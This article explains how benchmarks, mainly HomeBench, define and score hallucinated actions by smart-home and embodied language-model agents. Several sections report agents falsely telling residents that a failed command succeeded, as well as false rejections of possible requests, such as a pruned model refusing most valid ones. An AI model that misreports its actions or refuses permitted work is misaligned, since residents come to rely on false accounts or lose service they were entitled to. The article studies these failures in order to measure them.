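# Measuring hallucination rates in embodied and smart-home agents

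## What counts as a hallucinated action

When a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is connected to household devices or a robot, other software turns the model's text into actions. Some of these actions involve things that don't exist, such as an oven in a kitchen without one or a speed setting on a fan that can only be on or off. Researchers call these hallucinated actions. Since 2025, several groups have published benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, to measure how often hallucinated actions occur.

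The benchmarks define hallucinated actions differently. Some count only commands to things that do not exist, while others count nearly every error. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviours the benchmark counted.

### From request to command

A smart-home agent is a language model with access to a home's controls. An embodied agent plans or controls the actions of a body, which may be a robot or a character in a simulated house. Both depend on a description of their surroundings. In a smart home, that description comes from the device registry, which lists the rooms, the devices in each room, and each device's current state and supported functions.

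In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, to test models on possible and impossible requests. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a benchmark prompt that lists device settings. Under "master bedroom", for example, it shows a light that is on, with a brightness of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100 and three numbers for its colour. The prompt also includes the functions the model may call and ends with the user's request. The model must use only those functions, output only machine commands, and write `error_input` where a device or attribute does not exist.

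The reply is a line of text such as `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`. Software splits it into a room, a device, a function and a parameter, looks up the device and calls the function. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four parts and adds a verifier, a rule-based program that inspects each command before it runs. The verifier checks in order that the room exists, that the room contains the device, and that the device supports the function. If a check fails, it replaces the command with an error mark. Each check is a simple lookup because the registry is a finite list. The verifier does not check the parameter.

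Plans for robots pass through more stages. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study planners that receive a list of the objects in a scene and their states, then write goals such as "the book is inside the carton". Other modules then work out the movements, so an error in the goal affects every later step. Vision-language-action models instead turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. They produce no object names, so a list of names cannot be used to determine whether they acted on something imaginary.

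### Hallucination in text and in action

In work on text, "hallucination" covers two faults. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. A model makes the first kind of error if it names the wrong capital of Australia, and the second if it reports the bedroom lamp as on when its prompt lists the lamp as off.

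*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines an output as a hallucination if it implies at least one observable claim that is false in a reference world. This definition can apply to commands, which are neither true nor false but can presuppose facts. For example, `kitchen.oven.turn_on()` presupposes that the kitchen has an oven. The tester must first specify the reference world, the inputs available to the model, and which source prevails when sources conflict. In a smart home, the registry can serve as the reference world, and the prompt contains the available inputs. The `error_input` rule determines which source prevails when a user mentions an oven that is not in the registry.

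General knowledge is of little help in determining what a particular home contains, and it may mislead an agent. Because most kitchens have an oven, an agent may try to use one in a kitchen that has none. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found what looks like the same tendency in agents that operate websites. The most common invented actions in their data targeted a "Search", "Explore" or "Find" element that suited the agent's strategy but was not on the page.

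### Narrow and broad definitions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the agent's task instructions, the history of its own actions and their results, or its current observations of the environment. Using made-up functions or pursuing wishes the user never expressed is unfaithful to the instructions. Redoing a completed step is unfaithful to the history, and clicking a button that is not on the screen is unfaithful to the observations.

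They also treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. A wrong action is one that leads to a failed or unwanted outcome. The agent may not know how a program works, it may plan badly (a simulated character tries to walk before it has stood up), or its history may be too long for the model's input. A hallucinated action comes specifically from "fabricated or misperceived information" in the agent's context.

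One case from Zhang and colleagues contains an action that is merely wrong, followed by a hallucinated one. An agent in an office chat program has to message two coworkers, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. It tries to open Mark's conversation with a malformed click command, which has no effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor knowledge of web interfaces, so it is merely wrong. The screen still shows Mike's conversation, but the agent carries on as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike. Sending that message is the hallucinated action because it contradicts what the agent had just observed.

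The distinction is sensible, but it depends on why the agent made an error, and a benchmark usually records only commands. The same bad click could come from misreading the page or from not understanding buttons. A lookup rule, which checks each output against what is present or permitted, avoids having to guess what went on inside the model. Chakraborty and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if it mentions an object that is absent from the scene or a state that isn't permitted. Aghzal and colleagues give the agent a list of the actions that a page allows and count any action not on the list. By that rule, 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, were hallucinations. However, such a rule can't detect when an agent acts on the wrong item if that item exists.

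In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) attempt something similar for robot arms, where there are no names to look up. They define "state hallucination" as a robot continuing as though it had achieved something it has not. They record a hallucination if the gripper closes on empty air, and an ordinary failure if it touches the object but the object slips. This makes Zhang and colleagues' distinction observable but loses some accuracy, because an arm that misjudges the distance by a centimetre may be recorded as either, depending on whether it brushes the object.

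The survey by Lin and colleagues defines agent hallucinations more broadly, as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence. It sorts them by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, or communication between agents. For household devices, the execution stage matters most. At this stage, the survey distinguishes choosing a tool (a function that the agent can call) from supplying its inputs. In its travel example, an agent that should call "recommend tourist spots" instead calls "get kyoto travel info", a function that does not exist. This is a tool selection hallucination. If the agent picks the right function but adds a language setting that the function does not accept, that is a tool calling hallucination. The survey also counts choosing an irrelevant tool as a hallucination, even if the tool exists.

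Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, list five conditions, any of which makes a tool call hallucinated:

- the function does not exist;
- it exists but does not suit the request;
- an argument lies outside the valid range;
- a required argument is missing;
- the model produces an answer itself when it should have called a tool.

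Their labels are cruder than their list. For each of 2,411 test items per model, they compare the model's call with a reference call and label it hallucinated if the function name differs or the arguments still don't match after normalisation. Treating every such difference as a hallucination may be tolerable for their material, such as loan and body-mass index calculations, where there is usually one right call. It suits a home less well, since "make the kitchen brighter" has many acceptable answers.

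Other papers use even broader definitions. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole run as hallucinated if its final answer is plausible but wrong. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) reserves "action hallucination" for movements that break physical constraints, such as a grasp through a solid object, but its "plan hallucination" includes any sequence of valid movements that misses the goal. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which concerns the response to computer break-ins, applies the label to any action that doesn't reduce the expected time left to complete the task, such as shutting down a real but unrelated component. These definitions cover almost every wrong action, so the subset claim in MIRAGE-Bench no longer separates hallucinated actions from other wrong ones.

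### A household with four devices

A small invented home with three rooms illustrates the differences. The kitchen has a light, the bedroom has a lamp and a fan, and the study has a dehumidifier with adjustable intensity. The fan can only be on or off. The registry lists nothing else. A resident makes six requests.

| Case | Request | What the registry lists | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn on the kitchen light | Kitchen light | `kitchen.light.turn_on()` |
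| B | Turn on the bedroom lamp | Bedroom lamp | Refusal |
| C | Turn on the kitchen oven | No oven | `kitchen.oven.turn_on()` |
| D | Set the store-room dehumidifier to 0 | No store room; a dehumidifier in the study | `study.dehumidifier.set_intensity(0)` |
| E | Turn off the garage heater | No garage, no heater | Refusal |
| F | Set the bedroom fan to high | Fan with on/off only | `bedroom.fan.set_speed(high)` |

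The requests for the oven, the store-room dehumidifier, the garage heater and the fan speed are invalid, meaning the agent cannot carry them out because a room, device or function is missing. The agent handles the kitchen light (A) and the garage heater (E) correctly. The other four answers are each wrong in a different way.

The oven command (C) contains a *fabricated device*, one that does not exist in the home or in the room the command names. An oven in another room, such as the study, would not make the command valid. The fan command (F) contains a *fabricated function* because the fan exists but has no adjustable speed. Every definition above that relies on a lookup can be adapted to catch both, although Chakraborty and colleagues focus mainly on objects and would need a list of functions to catch the fan command.

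The dehumidifier command (D) is a *wrong-entity error*, a valid command to a real device that the user did not ask for. It is modeled on a case that Jin and colleagues report, in which SAGE, an agent framework that calls tools in a loop, was asked to set the dehumidifiers in the store room to 0. The store room had no dehumidifier, and SAGE produced a command that set the one in the study. They call this "forced grounding" or "forced hallucination". The command would pass all three of their verifier's checks, because the study exists, it contains a dehumidifier, and the dehumidifier's intensity can be changed. Those checks compare the command with the home. Catching the error also requires comparing the command with the request, which their framework does in an earlier step.

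The refusal to switch on the lamp (B) is a *false rejection*, meaning that the agent refuses a request it could have carried out. Li and colleagues give an example in which the master bedroom light was off, the user wanted it at 50 percent, and GPT-4o returned `error_input`. They suggest that the model may have interpreted "off" as "inoperable". If so, the refusal resulted from a misperception and could arguably count as a hallucination. Li and colleagues call this error "unfaithfulness", but Zhang and colleagues use that word for hallucination itself, so the two papers apply the same term to different categories.

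False rejections should be counted separately because an agent that refuses every request never fabricates a device. Such an agent would have a perfect record on the oven, the fan and the heater, but it would be useless. Any rate of hallucinated actions should therefore be reported with the rate of false rejections. Measuring false rejections requires the device registry as well as the agent's text, because the agent may refuse the lamp and the heater in identical words, and only the registry shows which refusal was right.

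### Disputed cases

The dehumidifier (D), where the agent operates a real device but the wrong one, is the hardest case to define. One reason to call it a hallucination is that the missing store room triggers the error in much the same way as the missing oven does. Li and colleagues write that a request for a non-existent device or function leads the model "to hallucinate and operate the wrong device". Another reason is that the error has consequences. A command to a non-existent oven will normally fail, but the command to the study takes effect and may leave something in the house damp.

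In other cases, nothing in the model's command is made up. Chakraborty and colleagues describe models that respond to a request for a missing washing machine by turning on the shower, and they classify this as a planning failure rather than a hallucination. One of their examples seems to me hard to reconcile with a definition based on misperception. Asked to pick up a cat that was not in the scene, a model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, then set itself the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. It had read the scene correctly, but its action was unfaithful to the task instructions. Zhang and colleagues' categories would therefore include it, but their account of where hallucinations come from would not.

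The command alone does not show whether an agent confused two rooms or knowingly chose a substitute, but a record of its intermediate steps can help. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark in which the agent must work out which device a person means, uses the neutral term "wrong pick" for a device other than the intended one, and reports how many wrong picks came from agents that had not read the state of any device beforehand. Counting wrong-entity errors separately, whatever they are called, loses no information, whereas combining them with fabricated devices hides that a registry check catches only the fabricated ones.

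**A synonym for a real object.** Suppose the agent had answered the lamp request with `bedroom.light.turn_on()`, but the registry has only `bedroom.lamp`. Chakraborty and colleagues count such synonyms as hallucinations. If the scene lists a "washer" and the output mentions a "washing machine", they treat the output as naming an object that is not in the scene. The argument for this strictness is that the software receiving the output matches names exactly. In one of their examples, the model's goals place the detergent in a "pail" and then put a "bucket" next to the basin. The scene has only one container, but a planner that takes the names literally would look for two.

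However, the model has clearly understood what is in the room, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on agents in industrial workflows, accepts content that the evidence either contains or "semantically" entails, which would presumably include the washing machine. Agents have to translate between names anyway, because residents don't always use the names in the device registry. Mapping "storage room" to `store_room` is correct, while mapping "store room" to `study` is the dehumidifier error. A benchmark that accepts synonyms needs a cutoff somewhere between these two cases.

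An agent can invent a parameter value for a real device and function, as when the resident says "turn the study dehumidifier down" and the agent sets it to 30. Lin and colleagues count fabricated parameters as hallucinations, and Healy and colleagues would label any value that differs from the reference as one. The objection is that a vague request forces the agent to choose some number. The prompt in *SMH-Bench* (2026), another smart-home benchmark, tells the agent to act if the context determines a unique device, function and parameter, and otherwise to ask one clarifying question. This rule is workable, and under it the agent is at fault for guessing when it should have asked.

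An agent can set a wrong value without having guessed it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a media player is at volume 28 and the user asks to lower it by 3 percent. The expected command sets the volume to 25, but GPT-4o set it to 20. They attribute the error to inattention to the device's state, though it could as easily be bad arithmetic. A value of 150 on a scale that ends at 100 is easier to catch, because it is outside the range listed in the registry. A wrong value within the range will pass any check that does not also compare it with the request.

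In the final case, the fan returns an error, but the agent falsely reports success by telling the resident that the fan is now running on high. Lin and colleagues' definition of execution hallucinations centres on such claims, in which the agent says it completed a step that it never performed. The report is also unfaithful to the context in the ordinary textual sense, and the resident will probably rely on it.

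Some would count false reports separately from hallucinated actions, because a report is not an action. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) treats "overclaiming" as its own category, distinguished from similar faults by what the statement is about, what it is checked against and what provokes it. The cause may also lie partly outside the model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut it by an order of magnitude. With the same model, a test home whose devices fail silently will therefore produce more false reports than one with clear error messages.

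*HINTBench* (2026) avoids this disagreement by judging the action and the later report separately when they occur at different steps. The fan example would then count as two errors, a call to an unsupported function and a false statement about its result. A third would follow if the resident next asked for the fan to go "back to low" and the agent sent another speed command. That command would contradict the error already in the agent's history, so Zhang and colleagues would call it a hallucinated action even if they had not counted the earlier report as one.

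## How HomeBench builds and scores invalid requests

Li and colleagues built HomeBench around invalid requests, like those for the oven and the fan speed, which earlier smart-home datasets left out. About 63 percent of its 17,366 test requests ask for at least one thing the home cannot do. A program scores each reply by comparing it with a stored answer, which is `error_input` for anything impossible.

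### Homes with known gaps

Li and colleagues wrote small Python programs to represent 15 types of household device, including lights, heaters and robot vacuum cleaners. Each device has a few basic functions, such as turning on and off. The researchers added other functions at random, so one fan may have a speed setting while another has none. They also designed twelve rooms and wrote rules for filling them with randomly chosen devices. Each of the 100 homes has at least ten types of device.

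HomeBench's published code for the living room keeps two lists, one of devices in the room and one of devices the room lacks. Every living room has a light. The code then gives the room either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, with equal probability, and adds whatever it didn't select to the list of absent devices. It selects between a humidifier and a dehumidifier in the same way. Six other devices, including the curtain and the media player, each have an even chance of being present or absent.

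The average living room therefore lacks 5.5 of twelve possible devices, and 2.5 of those are the counterpart of something the room does have. Li and colleagues introduced these exclusions to stop devices from working against each other, but a side effect is that many missing devices have a near substitute in the same room. Humidifiers and dehumidifiers share the same four functions (on, off, intensity and mode), so an agent that swaps one name for the other will often produce a command that runs but does the opposite of what the resident asked. Using an air conditioner in place of a missing heater is less absurd, since some air conditioners can heat, but the stored answer is `error_input` in both cases.

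### Writing requests from commands

For valid requests, Li and colleagues first listed every command that a home would accept, with its room, device, function and parameter. They then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, turn each command into something a person might say. For invalid requests, they picked devices or functions that a room lacks, wrote commands that would have used them, and had GPT-3.5 reword those in the same way.

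In their sample listing for a master bedroom, the heater has a mode and a fan speed but no temperature setting, and the fan can swing but has no adjustable speed. Asking for that fan to go on high would be invalid because the function is missing, as in the invented household. Li and colleagues don't report how many invalid requests involve a missing device and how many a missing function. Their procedure, as described, starts from rooms that exist, so it wouldn't produce a request like the one for the garage heater, where the room is missing too.

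Writing the answer first takes little effort and gives every request a definite answer, but the sentence may not match the command. In the second of the two examples in GPT-3.5's instructions, a command with the note "decrease 1 percent" becomes a request to lower the air conditioner by 1 degree. Similarly, the stored answer for the media player at volume 28 treats a 3 percent decrease as three points on the scale, so a model that took 3 percent of 28 and answered 27 would fail.

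A worse problem with the same media player example is that the user asks for the player on the balcony, but the stored answer changes the one in the living room. This mistake may be only in the paper's table. If it is also in the data, a model could pass only by making a wrong-entity error.

Li and colleagues compared 200 samples per method and judged GPT-3.5's sentences to be about as good as human ones, at a cost of less than 50 cents instead of about $25. For each home, they then sampled 10 percent of the requests and scored them on whether they were fluent, suited the home's rooms and devices, and matched the underlying commands. Any mismatch meant a score of zero. They accepted a home's data when the score was above 4, and repeated the process until they had 100 homes. Because they accepted whole homes, faulty requests could remain among the 90 percent they didn't sample.

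### Five types of request

The dataset has 173,647 requests, and Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of them for testing. They sort the requests by whether one device or several are involved, and by whether the home can carry them out.

| Type | Stored answer | Test requests | Average devices per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid single-device | One command | 6,187 | 1.00 |
| Invalid single-device | One `error_input` | 6,765 | 1.00 |
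| Valid multi-device | Several commands | 245 | 2.98 |
| Invalid multi-device | Several `error_input` marks | 97 | 2.30 |
| Mixed multi-device | Both commands and `error_input` marks | 4,072 | 6.21 |

Li and colleagues made multi-device requests by drawing commands at random from the valid and invalid pools. A long random draw will almost always contain some of each, so the mixed requests are numerous and long. Their length makes a low score on them hard to interpret. An agent that gets each operation right 90 percent of the time, independently, will complete 81 percent of two-part requests but only 53 percent of six-part ones, even if mixing valid and invalid operations doesn't confuse it.

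The invalid multi-device group has only 97 requests, which is too few for a precise estimate. A success rate of 50 percent in this group would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Later papers use different parts of the benchmark, so two papers that report success on HomeBench may not have tested the same thing. Jin and colleagues describe a set of 2,500 requests, 38.6 percent of them invalid. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results only on the 342 multi-device requests that are wholly valid or wholly invalid. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a subset of the mixed requests because they were the hardest. *SCENIC* (2026) applies HomeBench's categories to a new benchmark of 200 entries but leaves out the two wholly invalid types.

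### The prompt

The prompt contains the full list of devices, states and functions, along with the `error_input` rule, and is more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments) long. It therefore gives the model everything needed to detect an impossible request, without relying on memory of the home or looking beyond the prompt for a device. The model has to find the right room in a long list and detect that something the request needs is missing.

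Li and colleagues ran each model with this bare prompt and again with four worked examples added. The examples also clarify what counts as an error and how to report it. The bare prompt mentions non-existent devices and attributes, and a note in one example extends this to missing methods. More importantly, the bare prompt does not specify whether a request with three impossible parts needs one `error_input` or three. The mixed example settles this by showing two `error_input` entries in a row.

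Another example misspells the air conditioner as `air_conditione`, and *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* repeats the error in its version of the prompt. Li and colleagues' stored answers use the full word, so a model that copied the misspelling would be marked wrong.

### Success rate and F1

HomeBench scores whole requests with a strict success rate and uses F1 to give credit for individual operations. An operation is one complete command or one `error_input`.

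- Success rate = requests with every operation right ÷ all requests
- Precision (P) = correct operations ÷ operations in the model's answer
- Recall (R) = correct operations ÷ operations in the stored answer
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Su and colleagues ran the official scoring program and report that it compares the two answers as multisets: order doesn't matter but the number of copies does, so two `error_input` marks are not the same as one. The program micro-averages F1, which means it adds up the operations from all requests before calculating the score, so long requests weigh more. Mixed requests are 23 percent of the test set but contain roughly two-thirds of its operations, so they largely determine the overall F1.

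One of Li and colleagues' mixed requests has five parts: set the guest bedroom's air conditioner to 16 degrees, turn off the study lights, lower the volume of the balcony's media player by 30 percent, set the master bedroom's dehumidifier to 60, and set the bathroom heating to 27 degrees. The balcony and master bedroom parts are impossible, so the stored answer has three commands and two `error_input` marks.

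Suppose the master bedroom has a humidifier and a fan but no dehumidifier, and the model handles the other four parts correctly. The score then depends on the model's answer to the dehumidifier part.

| Answer to the dehumidifier part | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `error_input` | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| `master_bedroom.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(60)` | 80% | 80% | 80% | No |
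| `master_bedroom.fan.set_intensity(60)` | 80% | 80% | 80% | No |
| `master_bedroom.humidifier.set_intensity(60)` | 80% | 80% | 80% | No |
| Nothing | 100% | 80% | 89% | No |

Of the three wrong commands, the first contains a fabricated device, the second a fabricated function, and the third a wrong-entity error. All three get the same score, although only the third would affect the home, by making the bedroom more humid.

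Leaving the part out scores better on F1 than any of the wrong commands, which seems reasonable, but it still counts as a failure. This can penalise sensible behaviour. In a worked example from Jin and colleagues, a resident asks for a lamp, a missing kitchen dehumidifier and a door lock. The final output has commands for the lamp and the lock, plus a message that the dehumidifier was not found. That is a good answer for the resident. Under HomeBench's rule, the output would have an F1 of 80 percent and no success, because the message can't stand in for the missing `error_input`. (The algorithm that Jin and colleagues give does insert an error mark, as the benchmark requires.)

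The counting rule also affects requests in which every part is impossible. A model that answers a three-part request of this kind with a single `error_input` has recognised the problem, but it gets a recall of 33 percent, an F1 of 50 percent and no success. A model that did this on all 97 invalid multi-device requests would have a success rate of zero and an F1 of about 61 percent. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o had a success rate of zero and an F1 of 55 percent, so its much-quoted failure on these requests may be largely a failure to repeat `error_input` for each part.

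Because the scoring ignores order, an agent can also get credit for refusing the wrong request. Suppose a resident of the invented household asks for the kitchen light and the kitchen oven in one sentence. The agent refuses the light, which exists, and sends a command to the oven, which doesn't. Both decisions are wrong, but the agent's answer and the stored answer each contain one `error_input`, so the agent gets an F1 of 50 percent. This doesn't affect the success rate, since a full match requires every valid command to be there.

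The scoring also penalizes formatting errors. Li and colleagues mark `set_mode("fan_only")` as wrong because the stored answer, `set_mode(fan_only)`, has no quotation marks. They call such slips "key errors" and attribute about a third of GPT-4o's mistakes to them. The added quotation marks don't reflect a misunderstanding of the home. They are understandable, because the prompt lists the parameter as a string (`mode:str`) and the virtual devices are written in Python, where strings take quotation marks.

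### No hallucination rate

HomeBench does not publish a hallucination rate, and its scores cannot be converted into one. In the invented household, the agent gets one of the two valid requests right (the kitchen light) and one of the four invalid ones (the garage heater), so HomeBench would report success rates of 50 and 25 percent. The three failures on invalid requests (the oven, the dehumidifier and the fan) all count only as missing `error_input` marks.

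Subtracting the success rate on invalid single-device requests from 100 gives only an upper limit on hallucinated actions in that group, because the remainder also includes harmless replies. For example, "There is no oven in the kitchen" identifies the problem and issues no command, but it fails because it isn't the required fixed mark. Hallucinated actions can also occur on valid requests, such as when a model invents a function for a device that already has a suitable one, but those failures count toward a different score.

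Jin and colleagues call the result on invalid requests a "rejection rate", which is more accurate than calling its complement a hallucination rate. The rejection rate needs to be read alongside the results on valid requests, because a program that answered `error_input` to everything would succeed on all 6,765 invalid single-device requests and fail all the others, for an overall success rate of 39 percent. Ten of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested had a lower overall success rate than that with the bare prompt.

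Real models can drift towards this strategy. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, by researchers at Amazon's Alexa division, examines the effects of shrinking models by removing parts of them. One small model wrongly refused 7.7 percent of HomeBench's possible requests at full size. After the researchers removed half of it by one method and retrained it, it refused 80.8 percent. It also took no action on 99.9 percent of the impossible requests, so its results on those alone would look almost perfect.

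The same researchers recover some of the detail that the official scores lose. They split each command into an operation, a device, an argument and a value, and score each part separately. For `bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`, these are "set", "bedroom.light", "brightness" and 50. The separate scores can show that a model chose the wrong device but the right setting. They don't show whether the wrong device exists, because the researchers compare it with the stored answer rather than the device registry. Checking this requires the model's original outputs and a lookup like the one in Jin and colleagues' verifier. The homes are fully listed, so anyone who kept the outputs could run this check.

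### Scoring without running the command

HomeBench can score a model's answer without executing it. Li and colleagues argue that the right call is enough to pass because their virtual devices accept the same calls as physical ones would, and that testing is faster without waiting for devices to respond. This is a good design for testing whether a model can tell what is on a list from what isn't, because the same answer always gets the same score and no human or language model has to judge it.

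Matching against a stored answer works less well when several answers would be acceptable. A light at zero brightness may be as dark as one that is off, and a resident who wants the music to end may not care whether the agent calls `pause` or `stop`, but only one version matches. A benchmark that runs commands in a simulated home can compare the resulting states instead. HomeBench also cannot reward an agent for asking a question or for pointing out that there is a dehumidifier in the study.

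Because GPT-3.5 wrote the requests from commands that already named a room and a device, they tend to be explicit, unlike "It's stuffy in here." An agent could do well on HomeBench and still invent a device when it has to work out which one would help. The proportion of impossible requests is also a design choice, not an estimate of how often residents ask for things they don't own, so the overall score does not predict how often an agent would fail in an actual home.

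HomeBench's largest omission is what happens after the agent's first reply, because the test ends before the home responds. An agent whose oven command failed could apologise or try something else, while one that had set the wrong dehumidifier would see no error and have no reason to reconsider.

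## What HomeBench's results show about non-existent and wrong devices

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, so their results describe models from that period. With the bare prompt, eight of the 13 got fewer than 15 percent of the impossible single-device requests right. Adding four worked examples raised every model's score, some by a large amount, so many of the failures came from misunderstanding the required answer rather than misreading the home.

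### Scores with and without worked examples

The table gives success rates, in percent, for requests that involve one device and for all five types of request combined. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last four models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The bottom row is for a program that answers every request with a single `error_input`.

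| Model | Valid, bare prompt | Valid, with examples | Invalid, bare prompt | Invalid, with examples | Overall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.1 | 68.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.3 | 77.2 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.9 | 82.3 | 11.5 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.3 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 30.6 |
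| Gemma2-27B | 12.3 | 79.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 39.1 | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 66.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 67.7 | 7.4 | 79.3 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 67.6 |
| o1-mini | 38.7 | 75.4 | 20.3 | 86.8 | 69.5 |
| o3-mini | 27.6 | 83.8 | 45.4 | 88.4 | 74.4 |
| Always `error_input` | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 39.0 |

With the bare prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave the required answer to none of the 6,765 impossible requests. o3-mini gave it to 45.4 percent of them with the bare prompt and 88.4 percent with the examples. The examples don't describe the home under test, so o3-mini could have learned from them how to answer, but not which devices exist. Its F1 on impossible requests with the bare prompt was 57.5 percent, well above its success rate. When the stored answer is a single mark, such a gap suggests that the model often wrote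 the mark and then added something else.

Li and colleagues observe that larger models generally do better. But on impossible requests, when given examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored about half as much as Qwen2.5-32B, and Gemma2-27B about half as much as Gemma2-9B. Both larger models did better on possible requests, so they may have been more likely to issue a command whether or not the device existed.

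The examples can also do harm. When Li and colleagues added them to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt one at a time, a single example of a possible request raised the model's success rate on such requests from 30.4 to 73.4 percent, but all four examples together raised it to only 67.0 percent. They suspect that the examples confuse the model by omitting the state of the devices. One example looks particularly unhelpful because it answers "Turn on the light in the living room" with `error_input`, although HomeBench's published code puts a light in every living room. A model that imitated this example would refuse a request that the homes can carry out.

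### GPT-4o's 0.0 percent

HomeBench includes 97 requests with several parts, all impossible. GPT-4o succeeded on 0.0 percent of them with the bare prompt and on 61.9 percent (60 requests) when given four worked examples. The 0.0 percent is HomeBench's most quoted number, and in their abstract Li and colleagues present it as a sign that leading models can't cope with such requests "even with the help of in-context learning", meaning worked examples. The four-example result contradicts this.

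The zero probably results from how answers are counted, because one `error_input` can't stand for several impossible parts of a request. Writing a single `error_input` per request would give an F1 of 61 percent, and GPT-4o's was 55.2 percent. Its F1 would be 55 percent if it wrote one `error_input` for each of 88 requests and one wrong command for each of the other nine.

GPT-4o got over half of the parts right but completed none of the 97 requests, which would take a fault that spoils nearly every reply. The obvious candidate is a missing repeat of `error_input`. If GPT-4o had written the right number of answers and only misjudged some of the parts, with an independent 55 percent chance of getting each one right, it would have completed about 25 requests, and even more if its mistakes had clustered in the same requests.

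The improvement with examples fits this explanation, because one of the four examples shows two marks in a row. This is still an inference that only GPT-4o's actual replies could confirm.

It also doesn't explain every zero. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.0 percent on impossible multi-device requests with the bare prompt, and most had also failed on single impossible requests. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as it got 83.7 percent of the single ones right. Its F1 on the impossible multi-device requests was 23.2 percent, far less than one mark per request would earn. R1 also completed none of the possible multi-device requests, so it may have had a more general problem with the format of longer answers.

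Ninety-seven requests is a small sample, so the results are best read with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For GPT-4o's 0 out of 97, the interval runs from 0 to about 3.7 percent, because a model with a true rate of 3.7 percent would still fail all 97 requests about one time in 40. For 60 out of 97, it runs from about 52 to 71 percent. These ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the improvement. GPT-4o's 87.1 percent on the 6,765 impossible single-device requests has a margin of error of less than one point.

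These intervals cover only chance variation in which requests were included in the test. They assume that the requests are independent, which is doubtful when many share a home and a sentence pattern, and they don't allow for mistakes in the stored answers. Some requests were also apparently dropped from some runs, perhaps because the models returned no usable answer. Li and colleagues report a score of 64.04 percent for o3-mini with examples, but answering 62 of 97 requests correctly gives 63.9 percent, and answering 63 gives 64.9. The scores of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are also impossible with 97 requests.

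### What GPT-4o got wrong

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures into three types. The number they classified matches the run with four examples, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 87.1 percent of 6,765 requests, leaving 873 failures.

| Type of request | Failed requests | "Unfaithfulness" | "In-context attention error" | "Key error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid single-device | 1,593 | 805 | 120 | 668 |
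| Invalid single-device | 873 | – | 873 | – |
| Valid multi-device | 133 | 71 | 81 | 59 |
| Invalid multi-device | 37 | – | 37 | – |
| Mixed multi-device | 3,121 | 732 | 1,387 | 1,253 |

A multi-device request can have more than one type of error, so those rows add up to more than the number of failures.

"Unfaithfulness" here means false rejection. GPT-4o wrongly refused 805 of 6,187 possible single-device requests like the one for the bedroom lamp in the invented household (13.0 percent). It sent a command for 873 of 6,765 impossible ones like the one for the kitchen oven (12.9 percent).

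The two rates are almost equal, but in a real home false rejections would be more common. If one request in 20 were impossible, 1,000 requests would produce about 124 false rejections and about six commands that should not have been sent. The two kinds of error are similar in number in HomeBench because slightly more than half of its single-device requests are impossible.

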